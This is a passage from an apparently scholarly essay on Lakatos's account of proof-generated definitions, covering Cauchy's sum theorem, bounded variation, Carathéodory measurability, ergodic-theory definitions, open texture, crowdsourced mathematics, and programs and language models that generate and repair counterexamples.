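The faulty step is not hard to find once one looks for it, so it is odd that nobody found it until 1847. Lakatos argued that mathematicians did not yet know to look. Even in his own day, he wrote, the method of proofs and refutations seemed "paradoxical to many people". Abel's restriction also gave analysts a safe domain to work in, so they had less reason to return to the proof. Bloor's complaint that Lakatos's explanation is circular has some force, because saying that nobody used the method is close to restating that nobody found the flaw.

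Lakatos gives the central place to Seidel, who fits his pattern best, but Seidel was not the only discoverer. The encyclopedia article *Uniform convergence* names Seidel and the physicist George Stokes as independent discoverers, and quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy's judgement that "Weierstrass's discovery was the earliest" and that Weierstrass alone saw how important the idea was.

Historians have been harsher. Wolfson, in *Philosophy Enters the Mathematics Classroom* (1981), collects some of their objections. Ivor Grattan-Guinness called Lakatos's command of the history of this theorem inadequate. Another reviewer complained that Lakatos had separated the problem of convergence from other problems analysts were working on at the time, some of which helped shape the concept. Currie adds that Lakatos is inconsistent about Cauchy. Lakatos calls him a rigorous exception-barrer, without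 evidence that Cauchy took this attitude to the theorem on continuous sums, but elsewhere suggests that Cauchy did his best to ignore the exceptions.

### Whether Cauchy was wrong

Cauchy did answer his critics, in 1853. In that paper he required the sum of the terms from uₙ up to any later term to become "always" (*toujours*) infinitely small when n is infinitely large. He then tested the series

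sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …,

a close relative of Abel's, whose sum jumps at x = 0. At x = 0 itself every term is zero, so there is nothing left over after n terms. But Cauchy set x = 1/n, and the remainder after n terms became

sin((n + 1)/n)/(n + 1) + sin((n + 2)/n)/(n + 2) + …

For large n this is very nearly the area under the curve (sin t)/t from t = 1 onwards, cut into strips of width 1/n. The area is about 0.62 and does not depend on n. Cauchy concluded that the series does not satisfy his condition, and so is not an exception to his theorem.

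Many historians have read this as uniform convergence in older terms. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, object that "always" could not have extended the condition to more real values of x, because the series already had to converge at all of them. Cauchy also never wrote in the modern style, with an N chosen after ε and before x. They argue that his number line is better understood as containing infinitesimals, which are nonzero but smaller in size than every ordinary positive number. On their reading, "always" requires the series to converge at these values too, such as x = 1/n for infinite n.

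In the 1960s Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous with non-standard analysis. In his system, a sequence of functions converges uniformly exactly when it converges at the points that infinitesimals add as well as at the ordinary ones. For example, if n is infinite, the point 1 − 1/n is infinitely close to 1, and its nth power is infinitely close to 1/e, or about 0.37. For the powers of x to converge there, it would have to be infinitely close to 0. Someone who takes "everywhere" to include the added points will therefore deny that the powers of x converge everywhere from 0 to 1, and will not accept the jump as a counterexample.

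Lakatos took up this possibility in a later paper, "Cauchy and the Continuum". According to Currie, he now held that Cauchy had made no mistake in the usual sense, because under an older theory of the continuum that went back to Leibniz, the theorem was true and the proof was as good as an informal proof can be. But nLab reports that Lakatos thought it unhistorical to read either Weierstrass's or Robinson's definitions into Cauchy. Lakatos read Cauchy's x as a variable that could change as n grew, for instance by taking the values 1 − 1/n. Requiring fₙ(xₙ) to converge for every convergent sequence of points xₙ in a closed interval is equivalent to requiring uniform convergence on that interval, and it needs no infinitesimals.

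The evidence is better for 1853 than for 1821. *Cauchy's continuum* (2011) records the sceptic's objection that the one word "always" is weak grounds for crediting Cauchy with a new continuum. The reply is that his calculation at x = 1/n shows what he meant by the word. That is a fair reply, but the calculation comes thirty-two years after the theorem. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals*, Robinson took the 1821 version to require convergence only at ordinary points, and so to be false as stated, but took the 1853 version to be correct. Bascelli and colleagues say that their analysis of the 1853 text does not depend on whether Cauchy had changed his hypothesis or only clarified it. They are a party to this dispute and accuse the other side of crude mathematical errors.

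Lakatos's first account depends on what Cauchy meant in 1821. If Cauchy meant the stronger condition from the start, there was no false conjecture and no faulty lemma, and Seidel proved a different theorem, about a different continuum, rather than correcting Cauchy's. Currie describes Seidel's result, on this view, as a "radical reinterpretation" of Cauchy's. The case then looks more like the pupil Pi's history of polyhedra, and Abel would be the one who stretched a concept, because he called series convergent that Cauchy would not have. If Cauchy meant only ordinary points, Lakatos's first account holds, and the word "always" looks uncomfortably like Delta's "I meant".

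Even then, Cauchy did better than Delta, because he looked at his proof when he barred the counterexample. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) remarks that the stronger condition "bars Abel's counterexample", and the remainder Cauchy calculated is the first term of the inequality on which his proof depends. Whatever he meant, anyone who works with the real numbers as Weierstrass treated them needs more than pointwise convergence to prove the theorem. The dispute affects what the example shows about how mathematicians find definitions, but it hardly affects the case for the definition of uniform convergence.

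### Bounded variation

Lakatos's second appendix gives two more definitions that he considered proof-generated. One concerns how much a function goes up and down. Choose points a = x₀ < x₁ < … < xₘ = b along an interval and add up the changes in f from each point to the next, counting rises and falls alike as positive:

|f(x₁) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + … + |f(xₘ) − f(xₘ₋₁)|.

The function has bounded variation if there is a number that this total never exceeds, however many points we choose. For example, consider x² sin(1/x) and x sin(1/x) from 0 to 1, with both set to 0 at x = 0. Both swing infinitely often. The first has bounded variation because its swings shrink like 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, which have a finite sum. The second does not, because its swings shrink only like 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which have an infinite sum. Both functions are continuous, and a student who meets the definition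 in a textbook may well wonder why anyone would separate them.

The reason lies in Fourier series, which are series of sines and cosines whose coefficients are calculated from a given function. Abel's series is the one for φ/2. In 1829 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved that the Fourier series of a bounded function converges if the function has finitely many jumps and finitely many turning points. Most of his proof deals with intervals on which the function only rises or only falls, and he assumed finitely many turning points so that there would be finitely many such intervals. In 1881 Camille Jordan saw that this assumption was stronger than necessary. A function of bounded variation equals its starting value, plus its total rise so far, minus its total fall so far. Neither total ever decreases, so Dirichlet's argument works for each, and subtracting one series from the other gives the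 result for the original function. Jordan's theorem covers x² sin(1/x), which has infinitely many turning points, so Dirichlet's theorem does not cover it.

No counterexample forced this change, since Dirichlet's theorem was true. Jordan reached his definition by asking how little the proof needed to assume, so it fits Lakatos's general claim about proofs better than his claim about refutations. Like uniform convergence, Jordan's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The Fourier series of x sin(1/x) also converges, but proving this requires a different argument because the function is not of bounded variation near 0.

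### Carathéodory's measurable sets

The other definition comes from the theory of measure, which extends the idea of length from intervals to more complicated sets of points. Any set A on the line has an outer measure m*(A), roughly the smallest total length of intervals that will cover it. Outer measure is not always additive, because some very irregular sets split into two parts whose outer measures add up to more than that of the whole. In 1914 Constantin Carathéodory proposed to call a set E measurable if, for every set A,

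m*(A) = m*(A ∩ E) + m*(A \ E),

where A ∩ E is the part of A inside E and A \ E is the part outside. In other words, E has to cut every set cleanly in two.

This definition looks strange as an account of which sets have a length, because it seems to require testing E on every other set, including the badly behaved ones, to find out whether E is well behaved. The definition is designed for proving the extension theorem, which extends a measure from simple sets, such as finite collections of intervals, to a much larger class. The measures of sets in this class must add up properly, and combinations of these sets must also belong to the class.

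Two steps of the proof show what the definition does. Let E and F be measurable sets with no points in common. If we take A to be their union, the condition on E gives m*(A) = m*(E) + m*(F), so their measures add up. To show that the union is measurable, we take any set A, split it using E, and then split the part outside E using F. That part can be as irregular as A, so the condition on F has to hold for every set, not only for regular ones.

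Paul Halmos wrote in his 1950 textbook that the greatest justification of this complicated-looking concept was its "absolute complete success as a tool of proving the extension theorem". Werndl quotes him along with Lakatos's comment that the rationale of the concept "lies not in its intuitiveness but in its proof-ancestor". Halmos supports Lakatos on why mathematicians keep the definition, but he does not show how Carathéodory found it. Werndl treats a definition's justification and its discovery as separate matters, and Currie notes that bounded variation is the only definition in this appendix that Lakatos explains historically. Carathéodory could have reached his definition intuitively, because Henri Lebesgue had earlier used essentially the same test for sets inside an interval, with that interval as the only A.

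### Lakatos on textbooks

Lakatos thought such definitions look arbitrary because of the way mathematicians write. In *The deductivist versus the heuristic approach* (reprinted 2015), the appendix that contains these examples, he describes textbooks that start with "artificial and mystifyingly complicated" definitions, go on to theorems loaded with conditions, and put the proofs last. Students must watch this "conjuring act" without asking how it works. The textbooks leave out the failed conjecture and the counterexamples, which would explain the conditions.

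Lakatos's example was Walter Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*, which he considered one of the best books of its kind. Rudin introduces functions of bounded variation without saying why anybody should care about them. The reason comes later, in a theorem that these functions are Riemann–Stieltjes integrable, but Rudin doesn't explain why anybody should care about that kind of integral either. Lakatos commented that "two mysteries do not add up to understanding". He wanted authors to start from the naive conjecture and its proof, show how a counterexample breaks the proof, and introduce the definition when the proof needs it. He answered the complaint that such books would be too long by saying that someone should try writing one.

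Wolfson objects that Lakatos's history is not reliable enough to teach from. If Lakatos got the story of Cauchy's theorem wrong, a textbook built on it would replace the fiction of a perfect logical system with a fiction about the past. This is a good reason not to tell students that Cauchy blundered and Seidel corrected him, but a weaker reason not to show them the proof. In a passage that Currie quotes, Lakatos says that a heuristic presentation can leave out accidental errors and cover only those that later work built on. The nLab entry does much of what Lakatos asked for. It sets out Cauchy's argument with a question mark after the word "Proof", gives the powers of x as a counterexample, shows which choices conflict, and repairs the theorem in two ways, without settling whether Cauchy had made a mistake.

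## Definitions of randomness and the limits of Lakatos's account

Lakatos chose his own examples, so they can't show how many mathematical definitions came about in the way he described. Werndl tested his account on ergodic theory, a subject Lakatos had not written about. Ergodic theory studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change by a fixed rule. It grew out of Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases and took shape in the early 1930s. From the 1960s mathematicians also used it to study chaos, the unpredictable behaviour of systems that follow strict rules. They have several definitions of random behaviour in such systems. Werndl searched the original papers and later textbooks for the reasons mathematicians gave for the main definitions.

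### A circle, a coin and a square

A measure-preserving system consists of a set X of possible states, a measure μ that gives the sizes of subsets of X (X has size 1), and a reversible rule T that takes each state to the next. The rule must not change the size of any set A, so μ(T(A)) = μ(A). An example is a circle that we turn by the same irrational fraction of a full turn at every step. Each turn moves an arc around the circle without changing its length.

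Coin tossing is another example. A state is now a record of heads and tails that extends endlessly into the past and the future, and T shifts the record by one toss. The size of a set of records is its probability for a fair coin. For instance, the set of records with heads at three given places has size ⅛ both before and after a shift.

We can also generate coin tosses with a rule that leaves nothing to chance. Take a square with sides of length 1, stretch it to twice its width and half its height, cut it down the middle, and put the right half on top of the left. Follow a single point through many such steps, and write "heads" whenever it is in the left half of the square and "tails" whenever it is in the right. The entries are the binary digits of the point's starting horizontal coordinate, so if we pick the point at random, they have the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. Running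 the rule backwards gives the earlier entries, and the full record identifies the point, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. Mathematicians call two systems that match in this way isomorphic.

### Definitions that describe the world

Werndl calls a definition natural-world-justified if it captures an idea that people already had and that helps to describe or understand nature. One example is the definition of a *Bernoulli system* as any system isomorphic to a record of independent trials with fixed probabilities, such as throws of a die. It makes precise the idea that a system can follow a strict rule and still be equivalent to throwing dice. The stretched and stacked square is such a system.

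A system is *weakly mixing* if, for all sets A and B,

μ(Tⁿ(A) ∩ B) → μ(A)μ(B) as n → ∞,

where we may ignore some values of n, as long as their share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. (If we may not ignore any, the system is *strongly* mixing.) Two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. The definition therefore requires every event to be nearly independent of almost all events far enough in the past. In 1932 John von Neumann pointed out that it captures this idea, which became more important once people studied chaos, since such independence might make the weather, for instance, hard to predict.

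For the coin, let A and B both be the set of records with heads at the same three consecutive places. The size of Tⁿ(A) ∩ B is 1/16 for n = 1 and 1/32 for n = 2, because the two groups of three tosses overlap. From n = 3 onwards the groups don't overlap, and the size is ⅛ × ⅛ = 1/64. For the circle, let A and B both be the same half. As the circle turns, the size of Tⁿ(A) ∩ B keeps swinging between 0 and ½ instead of settling at ¼, so the circle is not weakly mixing.

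The *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy* measures how random a system is. We divide X into finitely many cells, a partition α, and note at each step which cell the state is in. H(α, T) is the average information per step that these notes contain in the long run, and the entropy h(T) is the least upper bound of H(α, T) over all partitions. For independent trials with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it comes to

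h(T) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits per toss, because its tosses are easier to guess. The turning circle has an entropy of 0.

### Definitions that meet a condition or drop one

Other definitions pick out the property that is equivalent to some condition mathematicians already care about. Werndl calls them condition-justified, and weak mixing is again an example. A system is ergodic if T maps no set onto itself except sets of size 0 or 1. The turning circle is ergodic. But if we run two copies side by side, a point on one and a point on the other stay the same distance apart. The pairs less than a quarter turn apart make up half of all pairs, and no pair ever enters or leaves that half, so the combined system is not ergodic. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf asked which systems remain ergodic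 when we pair them with a copy of themselves. The answer is the weakly mixing ones. Paul Halmos later took this as a sign that weak mixing is "more than an analytic artificiality".

Donald Ornstein restated the definition of a Bernoulli system in 1970 without mentioning isomorphism. He required a partition for which (i) the cells that the state occupies at different times are independent, and (ii) the partition and its shifts generate all the sets that have a size. The left and right halves of the square form such a partition. Werndl thinks that several philosophers misread this definition as an account of randomness. One group relied on (i) without mentioning (ii). To show the problem, she turns the square into a cube by adding a third coordinate that T never changes. The left and right halves still behave like coin tosses, so (i) holds, but points in the lower half of the cube always stay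 there, so the cube is not a Bernoulli system. Ornstein included (ii) because his definition had to be equivalent to the old one. Lakatos warned against looking for an intuitive idea behind a proof-generated definition that has none, and Werndl compares the philosophers' misreading to this mistake.

A third kind of definition removes a redundancy. Ornstein first defined a continuous-time Bernoulli system as one that gives a discrete-time Bernoulli system when observed at fixed intervals of any length. He then proved that checking one length is enough, so the shorter definition mentions only one. Werndl adds that the longer version may still be better for beginners because it is easier to understand.

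### How often Lakatos's kind occurs

| Justification | Definitions in Werndl's study |
|---|---|
| Captures an idea about the natural world | Weak mixing (one version), strong mixing, Kolmogorov-mixing, Bernoulli system (one version), Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy |
| Equivalent to a valued condition | Weak mixing (all versions), Bernoulli system (one version) |
| Removes a redundancy | Bernoulli system in continuous time, Kolmogorov system |
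| Proof-generated | Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy |

Only the entropy is proof-generated. In the 1950s mathematicians could compare systems by their spectra, which come from an algebraic description of how T acts on functions. They suspected that two systems could have matching spectra without being isomorphic, but nobody could prove it for the most important class of systems. Entropy settled the question, because isomorphic systems have the same entropy. All systems of independent trials match spectrally, but the fair coin has an entropy of 1 and the biased one about 0.47, so the two are not isomorphic. The textbook author Patrick Billingsley pointed out that H(α, T) for one conveniently chosen partition would have been useless here.

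Even this case fits Lakatos's pattern only loosely. In his main examples, a counterexample breaks a proof and somebody finds the new concept while repairing it. Here Andrei Kolmogorov used the new concept, entropy, to prove that there were counterexamples. His 1958 definition covered fewer systems than the one now in use, which Yakov Sinai published a year later, so the theorem could be proved without Sinai's definition.

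The table lists some definitions more than once because different arguments can justify the same definition in different ways. A single argument normally gives only one kind of justification. The exception, in Werndl's view, is when a definition is condition-justified and the equivalence is itself the conjecture people want to prove. The definition is then also proof-generated.

She concludes that Lakatos overlooked both this variety and the way the kinds combine. She finds the variety even in the subjects he wrote about. Measure theory, which includes Carathéodory's measurable sets, also uses σ-algebras, collections of sets that are closed under complements and countable unions. Many textbooks omit closure under countable intersections from the definition because it follows from the other conditions.

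Werndl rejects only the strong claim that in many subjects proof-generation is, or ought to be, the sole important way to justify a definition. Lakatos never said how widely his account of definitions applied, and he said in his thesis that his account of informal mathematics does not cover all of mathematics. Her claim that nearly all modern subjects contain several kinds of justification rests on one case study and her general knowledge of mathematics. But she also found that textbooks often give no reason for their definitions of weak mixing or entropy, as Lakatos would have expected.

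A defender of Lakatos could say that the definitions in the first row are naive concepts, which mathematicians will replace once somebody needs them for an important theorem. This doesn't fit weak mixing, which had theorems from the start and which textbooks still define as von Neumann and Hopf did, or Ornstein's shorter definition, which came out of a theorem. The reply is also too easy, because a defender could say the theorem is still to come for any definition that hasn't changed.

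Hopf's work suggests a better reply. He had conjectured that a system in continuous time is strongly mixing exactly when it is ergodic at every fixed interval. He could not prove this, and it later turned out to be false, so he looked for a weaker property that would make the equivalence true and arrived at weak mixing. He changed a concept to obtain a theorem he wanted, which is close to what Lakatos described, although he was not responding to a counterexample. By Werndl's own rule for overlaps, weak mixing is therefore arguably proof-generated as well as condition-justified. Lakatos's account then covers somewhat more than her count suggests, but it still leaves out the definitions that simply describe something.

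### Feferman's objections

The logician Solomon Feferman had raised broader objections at a conference in 1978. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, agreed with much of Lakatos but complained that Lakatos "plays only one tune on a single instrument". For example, Lakatos dated his method to the 1840s, so it can't explain how mathematics grew before then. Feferman also noticed that Lakatos often seems to be giving advice rather than describing what mathematicians did. If so, the objection about dates is much weaker.

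Feferman's point about concepts that mathematicians adopted without any refuted proof is harder to answer. They put imaginary numbers and points at infinity in geometry on a sound footing without specific counterexamples to prompt them. They also introduced very general concepts, such as that of a group, to organise large bodies of mathematics. Feferman saw proof-generated concepts as only a first step towards explaining how people find such organising ideas. De Benedetto (2023) treats the difference as a matter of degree, so that a concept's history can be more "Lakatosian" or more "Euclidean", and compares polyhedra with early concepts of a group and with quaternions, a four-dimensional kind of number. This seems more sensible than asking whether Lakatos's account is true of mathematics as a whole.

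Feferman also objected that all of Lakatos's conjectures have the form "every A is B". Mathematicians make other kinds of claims, such as that e^(iπ) = −1, or that there is an equation of degree 5 that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve. The second example partly weakens his objection, because such an equation is a counterexample to the claim that these formulas can solve every equation of degree 5. But no single counterexample can refute a claim that something exists, and Lakatos's rules give little help with such claims.

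He then tried to show that ordinary logic can describe what happened to Euler's formula, much as Currie's notation does. If the lemmas do not imply the formula, we look for a further property that makes the implication hold and add it to the hypothesis. This correctly describes the improved theorem. But satisfying the formula is itself such a property, and adding it gives Baltzer's empty theorem. Only the steps of the proof give us a reason to prefer "the faces are simply connected". Tanswell and colleagues make the related point that logic does not model how meanings change, because it requires words to keep the same meaning throughout an argument. They admit that this leaves open how an argument can be rigorous while meanings are changing.

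Feferman's best example of an unchanged concept is the positive integers. He calls the concept crystal-clear and says that nobody in the history of number theory has criticised a proof by questioning basic concepts about numbers. This seems right about the integers themselves, though number theorists do fit other definitions to theorems. They exclude 1 from the primes, for instance, because otherwise 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and factorisation into primes would no longer be unique. But that choice about the word "prime" leaves the concept of a positive integer as clear as before.

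### Twentieth-century and formalised mathematics

According to Werndl, the philosopher Mary Leng has argued that some of Lakatos's claims, including that counterexamples drive mathematics forward, may hold for older mathematics but not for twentieth-century mathematics. Werndl chose ergodic theory partly to address this objection. Her results support Leng on counterexamples, since in her account none of the main definitions of randomness arose because a counterexample had refuted an accepted theorem. But people used entropy to prove a particular theorem as late as the 1950s, which supports Lakatos on the role of proofs.

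David Corfield made the opposite objection in 1997. He argued that Lakatos did not mean his account to cover the established branches of twentieth-century mathematics, and that he failed to see how relevant it is even to highly formalised work. Werndl rejects the first claim because Lakatos applied his ideas to Carathéodory's work of 1914 and to modern metamathematics, the mathematical study of formal systems. She accepts the second, so she did not restrict her study to informal mathematics.

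### Whether "polyhedron" had a settled meaning

The objections so far concern how mathematicians choose definitions. Another question is whether a concept has a correct boundary before anyone defines it. *Mathematical concepts and investigative practice* (2011) distinguishes a "Fregean" view, after the logician Gottlob Frege, on which mathematical concepts are definite and fixed, from a "Lakatosian" one, on which people can modify them. On the Fregean view, the picture frame either fell under Euler's concept of a polyhedron or did not, so either Delta or Gamma was wrong.

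But Euler's usage may have left the question open. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a general account of such cases. A word has *open texture* if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. "Mother" is a standard example. If one woman provides the egg, another carries the child and a third brings it up, there is no point in asking which is the real mother, because nobody who used the word in the past had to choose. Waismann did not apply this account to mathematics, whose terms he thought were closed. He said that the description of a triangle is complete once we give its three sides.

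In *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, Shapiro (2025) answers that even "triangle" is unclear in a space of varying curvature, where it is hard to say what counts as a straight line. His main historical case is "polyhedron". Ancient geometers proved theorems about polyhedra without a definition that either included or excluded the frame, so in his view later mathematicians had to decide whether it was one. He considers studying Cauchy's proof and looking for a wider concept both fruitful ways to decide. He also would not take a side between Beta and Theta, who disagree about whether the new concept is an improved version of the old one or a different concept, because he agrees with Waismann that the expression "means the same" is too blurred to settle such questions.

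Computability is a second, more recent case. Suppose a program looks for a number's whole-number square root by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Given 7, it never finds one and never stops. Under the current definition, an algorithm computes a function if it gives the right value wherever there is one and no output elsewhere, so this program computes whole-number square roots. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argue that a proper algorithm must also register when there is no value. Shapiro thinks that nothing mathematicians had said or done by the 1930s decided between these two ideas.

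One theorem in favour of the accepted definition is that we can list all the computable functions as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. If every function on the list had a value for every number, then fₙ(n) + 1 would define a computable function of n that differs from every function on the list, which is impossible. There is no contradiction because some of the functions have no value for some numbers, so the new function may have no value where it was supposed to differ. Earlier usage left the choice of definition open, but mathematicians had a good reason for their choice, of the kind Lakatos described.

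Open texture threatens proof, because a theorem about all polyhedra is not secure if somebody can later decide that a strange new solid is a polyhedron. In *Open Texture and Mathematics*, Shapiro and Roberts (2021) connect the ways mathematics resists open texture with the importance it gives to proof and rigour. In a later paper, Shapiro says only that modern definitions of "polyhedron" and similar terms *appear* to leave no open texture.

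### Concepts as things to engineer

Even if earlier usage did not settle whether the frame is a polyhedron, we can ask which decision was better. Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts *conceptual engineering*. Tanswell (2017), in *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts*, argues that mathematical concepts have open texture in Waismann's sense, and that we can therefore engineer them too. Herman Cappelen had claimed that there are no conceptual "safe spaces", areas of thought whose concepts need no such attention. Tanswell denies that mathematics is an exception, though it looks like an obvious one.

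Tanswell draws on Sally Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, the one people think they are using, and an *operative* concept, the one their practice follows. He applies it to the foundations of set theory. It also fits Pi's defence of Delta, in which the refuters attack Legendre's manifest concept of a polyhedron while Delta protects the operative one.

Tanswell's case study is a current dispute about sets. Some set theorists believe there is a single universe of sets, and others believe there are many, none of them privileged. Tanswell thinks conceptual engineering offers a way to make progress on this dispute. One advantage is that people can compare concepts of set by what each is good for, without first agreeing on which is the true one.

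But to engineer a concept, we need some idea of what it is for. If any purpose will do, we face Currie's worry about merely vexatious stretching again. Werndl's kinds of justification give a partial list of good purposes. The list doesn't include Jonquières's purpose in using his test with planes, which was to keep out an awkward solid.

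## Studies of how people and programs handle counterexamples

Almost all the evidence so far comes from published papers and textbooks, and mathematicians usually remove their failed attempts before they publish. Since 2009, some mathematicians have also worked on problems in public, on websites that keep every comment, including the mistaken ones. Researchers can use these records to count how often people bring up counterexamples and see what they do next. Researchers can also test Lakatos's account by writing computer programs that follow it, because they have to specify a method exactly to program it.

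### Mathematicians talking online

Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, studied two such records, including a sample of conversations from MathOverflow, a site where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. Explicit examples for or against a conjecture appeared in 34% of the responses, and somebody acknowledged an error in 37% of the conversations. New definitions were rare, because most people asked about existing theories.

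The other record was the third "mini-polymath", an open invitation to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad in the comments of a blog. The problem concerns a finite set of points, no three of them on one line. In a process called a windmill, a line through one of the points turns clockwise about it until it meets another point, then turns clockwise about that one, and so on. The task is to show that some starting point and line make every point the pivot infinitely often. Twenty-seven people solved it in 74 minutes, and Martin and Pease sorted the 174 comments by main activity.

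| Main activity of the comment | Share |
|---|---|
| Examples and counterexamples | 33% |
| Conjectures | 20% |
| Steps and strategies of proof | 14% |
| Concepts | 10% |
| Other (cross-references, clarifications, social remarks) | 23% |

A later paper, *Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics* (Pease and Martin, 2018), reports that 83% of the example comments in one such conversation were about counterexamples or cases nobody had settled yet. Supporting examples, which had persuaded Euler, played a small part.

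One participant proposed an equilateral triangle with a fourth point at its centre. Once the windmill hit a corner, this person argued, it would go round the corners for ever and never return to the centre. "I must be missing something here", the comment ended. Four minutes later somebody replied that the windmill does come back. Martin and Pease explain that several people had pictured a half-line, sticking out from the pivot in one direction, where the problem meant a full line. They suspect that the word "windmill" misled people by making them think of sails. With a full line, a windmill that starts at the centre returns to it after every two corners. (From some starting positions at a corner it really does circle the corners for ever, which is why the problem asks only for one good start.)

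Martin and Pease class this as monster-adjustment, because the triangle stopped being a counterexample once people reinterpreted the moving line. This was a much smaller reinterpretation than the pupil Rho's recount of the urchin's faces. The problem used the word "line", so anyone who pictured a half-line had misread it, whereas no text settled whether the urchin has 12 faces or 60. The participants also trusted the Olympiad to have set a true statement, so they could assume that any counterexample contained a mistake. This made two of the responses Lakatos described, giving up the claim and restricting it, very unlikely.

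The labels are also rather loose. In one MathOverflow exchange, someone constructs long chains of subgroups using an odd prime q, a reader asks why q has to be odd, and it turns out not to have to be. Martin and Pease count this as monster-adjustment too, but add that it could be a variant of exception-barring in which people drop a condition they don't need. They say that "with sufficient ingenuity" most of their examples fit one or more of Lakatos's categories. If nearly any exchange can be made to fit, the fit is weak evidence that mathematicians follow his methods. The counts of examples are better evidence, since they don't depend on his labels.

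For their later paper, Pease and Martin dropped the labels and drew their categories from the text. They coded 160 comments from the first mini-polymath, about four-fifths of the discussion before the solution, and applied 98 different codes 646 times. People mostly used counterexamples to explain something, ask a question, develop a proof or point out an error. They rarely used examples to judge whether a conjecture was plausible. This agrees with Lakatos that counterexamples are often useful inside a proof, although nobody doubts that the main claim of an Olympiad problem is plausible. One participant guessed where the shortest route would lie and refuted the guess in the same sentence, so the "zero life-time" counterexamples that Alpha complained about do occur in practice. Pease did most of the coding and discussed disagreements with Martin, which is a weaker check than having two people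 code independently.

### A program that applies Lakatos's methods

Pease and her colleagues also built HRL, which extends Simon Colton's program HR. HR starts with a stock of objects, such as numbers or groups, builds new concepts from old ones, and conjectures whatever holds for all its objects. HRL runs several copies of HR as separate agents, each with its own objects and measures of what is interesting, and a central agent directs the discussion. Pease's thesis, *A Computational Model of Lakatos-style Reasoning*, describes how agents with different objects form different theories, then look for counterexamples to each other's conjectures and suggest repairs.

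Pease and Martin explain counterexamples using the claim that every integer has an even number of divisors. Suppose that one agent has only the numbers 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The claim is true of all of them, so the agent can propose it. A second agent has 4 and 9, which are counterexamples because each has three divisors. To restrict the conjecture, the agents need a concept that covers 4 and 9 but none of the other numbers. "Square number" and "square of a prime" fit these examples equally well, but excluding only squares of primes would leave the conjecture false, because 16 is not the square of a prime and has five divisors.

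A proof settles the choice. A number's divisors come in pairs that multiply to give the number, such as 3 and 4 for 12. The count of divisors is therefore even unless one divisor is paired with itself, as 2 is for 4, which happens exactly when the number is a square. Seeing where the pairing fails gives the right concept immediately, whereas the agents have to guess it from examples.

A related program, the Theorem Modifier, combines the two approaches. It tries to prove a conjecture and, if it fails, uses supporting examples and counterexamples to find modified versions that it can prove. Pease and Martin report what it did with the false claim that all groups are Abelian. A group is a set with a way of combining any two elements, where one element e changes nothing and every element has an inverse that takes it back to e. The group is Abelian if the order never matters, so that ab = ba.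 Rearrangements of three objects form a group that isn't Abelian, since swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first.

The program failed to prove the original claim but returned a modified theorem, that all self-inverse groups (those in which every element is its own inverse) are Abelian. This holds because ab is its own inverse, so abab = e, and multiplying by a on the left and b on the right gives ba = ab.

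This run is exception-barring followed by a proof. The new claim holds, so it passes the second of the three questions about a revised definition. But it didn't come from a failed step in a proof, and it excludes more than it has to. For example, it excludes the group formed by adding hours on a three-hour clock, which is Abelian but not self-inverse, because 1 + 1 is 2 rather than 0. Beta's restriction of Euler's formula to convex solids had the same fault.

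To write such programs, people had to specify things that Lakatos left vague. For example, Martin and Pease separate monster-barring from monster-adjustment by which concept changes. Barring redefines the concept that sets the conjecture's domain, such as "polyhedron", and adjustment redefines a concept used to define that one, such as "face". This rule is clear enough to program, but it does not quite match the dialogue. Delta redefined "polygon" to exclude the urchin, so under this rule he was adjusting a monster rather than barring it.

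Lemma-incorporation needs a proof whose steps the program can inspect, so in *Bridging the gap between argumentation theory and the philosophy of mathematics*, Pease, Smaill and colleagues had to work out a representation of Cauchy's proof. They also needed a way to decide who speaks next, which Lakatos decides himself in his classroom dialogue. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) describes how Pease and others later turned Lakatos's theory into turn-taking rules for a dialogue game, but its own aim is to understand what people actually say in mathematical arguments.

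Pease hypothesised in the thesis that Lakatos's methods are definite enough to be algorithms and that representing them this way is useful. HRL makes the first hypothesis plausible, but it is not evidence that mathematicians reason like this. It also answers only part of Currie's objection to the rules, because somebody still has to give the agents their measures of what is interesting.

### Repair without a theorem

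All these studies concern claims that somebody wants to prove. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) instead looks at definitions of everyday concepts, which serve no theorem. Philosophers have long proposed such definitions, looked for cases they get wrong, and revised them. Drucker and Mahowald had language models do this for ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "sandwich", "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. One model instance then described a case the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

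The repair instructions ruled out changing the subject, making the definition trivial, and merely listing exceptions. Lakatos would have approved, since his own examples include the last two moves. Baltzer's definition of a polyhedron is trivial, and the character Beta began by listing exceptions.

In some chains, three models from different companies (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) took turns at random. In others, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the study, played both parts. Opus also judged which counterexamples were valid.

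| | Mixed models | Opus 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds per chain | 50 | 10 |
| Valid counterexamples in the first round | 48% | 69% |
| Valid counterexamples late in the chain | 9% (last round) | 17–30% (last five rounds) |
| Valid counterexamples overall | 21% | 36% |

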